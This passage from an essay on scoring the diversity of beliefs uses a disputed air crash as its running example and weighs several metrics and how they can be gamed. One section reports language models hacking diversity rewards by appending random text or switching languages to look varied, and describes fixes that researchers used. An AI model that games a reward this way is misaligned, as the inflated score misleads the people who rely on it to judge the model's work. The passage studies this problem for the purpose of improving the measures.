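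*YourBench* (2025) also scores validity separately from diversity, in exam questions written by language models. People vote on whether each question is valid, and the paper finds a trade-off between validity and the range of topics covered.

The crash would be harder to score than any of these tasks. *HypoSpace* could use a program to list every valid hypothesis and check each proposal against the data, but no program can do that for a disputed air crash. Surveys of human beliefs would also have to deal with people who lie, guess or refuse to answer.

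### Which score suits which view?

Someone who values variety of belief for its own sake would choose the plain count. Mill, who welcomed agreement on the truth, would not, and Feyerabend would probably prefer a count of the theories under development. The plain count doesn't require anyone to judge what is true, but it still depends on deciding when two statements make the same claim. Wright and colleagues used a program for this, and an automated check estimated that it wrongly left claims out of a group about 14% of the time. Such mistakes make the output look more varied than it is.

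A veritist such as Goldman would look first at the accuracy figure, and at diversity only as a clue to whether people are still making useful discoveries. The validity filter might appeal to him because it doesn't count the loss of a false belief, but he couldn't use it to detect a takeover. To measure accuracy, someone has to judge whether each belief is true, so the figure is only as reliable as the people judging.

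People who value dissent only while a question is open might like the discount, since they could start with a weight of 1 and reduce it as evidence came in. But a lower weight changes the score even if nobody changes their mind. In the mixed state, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.05 would lower the score from 3.41 to 1.21. It would be clearer to report diversity alone on the first day, and report accuracy alongside it once investigators have found the cause. Someone would then have to decide when the cause has been found and how certain they need to be.

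On the view that we should protect disagreement about values, researchers would score factual questions and value questions separately. They could report accuracy and diversity for what caused the crash, but only diversity for whether to ground the aircraft. If half the population wanted to ground it and half didn't, diversity on that question would be 2, and a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. Someone would first have to separate the two questions. On Hand's version of the view, researchers might also filter out moral positions that no good argument supports.

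None of the four views supports using the quality-weighted score for a settled question with one answer. The score suits people looking for many good answers, but they have to put a number on each answer's quality, which is harder than deciding whether the answer is true.

### How people and AI systems could game the scores

People who have a reason to raise a score may find ways to do it that nobody intended, and language models trained to maximise a score can do the same. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for answering mathematical questions correctly and for varying its responses. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses look more diverse. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, dealt with this by having a reward model judge the whole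 response instead of only the final answer.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward that multiplied quality by diversity, and compared two ways of measuring diversity. When they rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other response, a model working on mathematics often switched to another language or commented on the problem's difficulty. It solved 22.5% of competition problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for a model trained without a diversity reward. When they instead used a classifier that compared the meaning of responses, the model solved 26.9%. The problem therefore lay largely in the measure of diversity, although a model might also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

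Developers can add further protections. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that gives a response credit for diversity only if its quality passes a threshold that depends on the prompt. It also deducts points for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors, though these deductions only block tricks that somebody has anticipated.

Surveys of beliefs have similar weaknesses. Splitting the missile theory into an American missile and a foreign one, with 50 believers each, would raise the plain count in the mixed state from 3.41 to 3.66 without changing anyone's mind. A validity filter is even easier to exploit. If researchers recorded "a bolt failed" and "metal fatigue caused the crash" as different beliefs, and half of the 600 gave each answer, the filtered score would double from 1 to 2.

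Reporting accuracy separately makes it harder to hide a takeover, but it doesn't prevent cheating. A government could pad the survey with easy questions. If everyone answered 99 easy questions correctly and 2.5% were right about the crash, the average accuracy would be 99%. The government could also publish results for each question but control which answers are labeled true. Labeling the missile theory true during the takeover would raise the reported accuracy on the crash from 2.5% to 90%. Outsiders can guard against both only if they can see the questions, the labels and the reasons for the labels.

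### Measuring the conditions instead

Imagine two countries that have both reached the corrected state. In one, anyone can read the critics' objections to the inquiry and the investigators' replies. In the other, the government has shut down the critics' websites and every newspaper prints the same bulletin. Accuracy is 90% and diversity is 1.59 in both, because the same number of people hold each belief. To tell the countries apart, we would have to measure how people reached their beliefs and whether they could find out if they were wrong.

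A diversity metric could measure whether people can still find dissenting arguments, using a method adapted from Kirsten and colleagues. They compare a model's accessible diversity, the answers it gives under ordinary prompting, with its latent diversity, the answers it gives when a researcher keeps asking for new ones and rules out those already given. Accessible diversity was sometimes as little as 1% of latent diversity. They count only valid answers, but a researcher could instead count objections from a list of those that critics of the inquiry have made. If two of 20 objections appeared in ordinary conversations and 18 appeared after persistent questioning, the ratio of accessible to latent diversity would be about 0.11.

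A low ratio might be reasonable for a settled question, since few people want flat-earth arguments in every answer about the planet. It would be more worrying if the objections didn't appear even when someone asked for them. Researchers would also have to check that the objections were genuine, because repeated questioning can lead a model to make things up. In the test by Kirsten and colleagues, 71% of the names that the model Qwen 2.5 gave under repeated prompting were invalid.

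We could also test whether people can state the opposing case. They can do this without believing it, as Lycan's semester as a dualist showed. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which people write as if they held a view they reject, and readers try to tell their work from that of real believers. Researchers could ask some of the 900 people who accept the inquiry's findings to write a short argument for the missile theory, then mix these with an equal number of arguments by some of the 25 who believe it. If missile theorists could do no better than chance at telling them apart, that would show that the writers understood their opponents well. Asking the writers what is wrong with the argument would show whether they also understood the evidence.

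It also matters whether people agreed independently. If their errors are correlated, a large number of people may provide little more evidence than a few. For n people whose errors have an average correlation of r, the average of their judgements is about as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, the agreement of 900 people is worth that of about ten independent people. With a correlation of 0.01, it is worth about 90. Nobody can observe these correlations directly in a single case like the crash, but a survey could ask people where they learned what they believe. Researchers could then apply Hill–Shannon diversity to the sources. If the 900 relied equally on four newspapers, the diversity of their sources would be 4, but it would be only 1 if all four had copied the same bulletin.

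Mill would probably prefer these measures to any score based on counting beliefs, because they show whether people can still accept his "standing invitation" to prove a belief wrong. They would also appeal to someone who fears that the missile theory might be true, because they show whether anyone can still check it.

People can use these measures without deciding whether the missile theory is true, but they still have to judge which objections belong on the list and whether they are stated fairly. The measures can also be gamed. A government could leave one critical page online where no search engine would list it, or make pupils memorise a weak objection and its answer. A broadcaster could rewrite one bulletin for five channels. Testers could respond by searching as an ordinary user would, asking pupils about an objection they hadn't studied, and tracing news reports to the original documents.

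Good conditions don't guarantee that people will find the truth. The takeover could happen in a country where every document was public and people could explain the inquiry's case and had read widely before rejecting it. All three measures would look good, and only the accuracy figure would show that 975 people were wrong.
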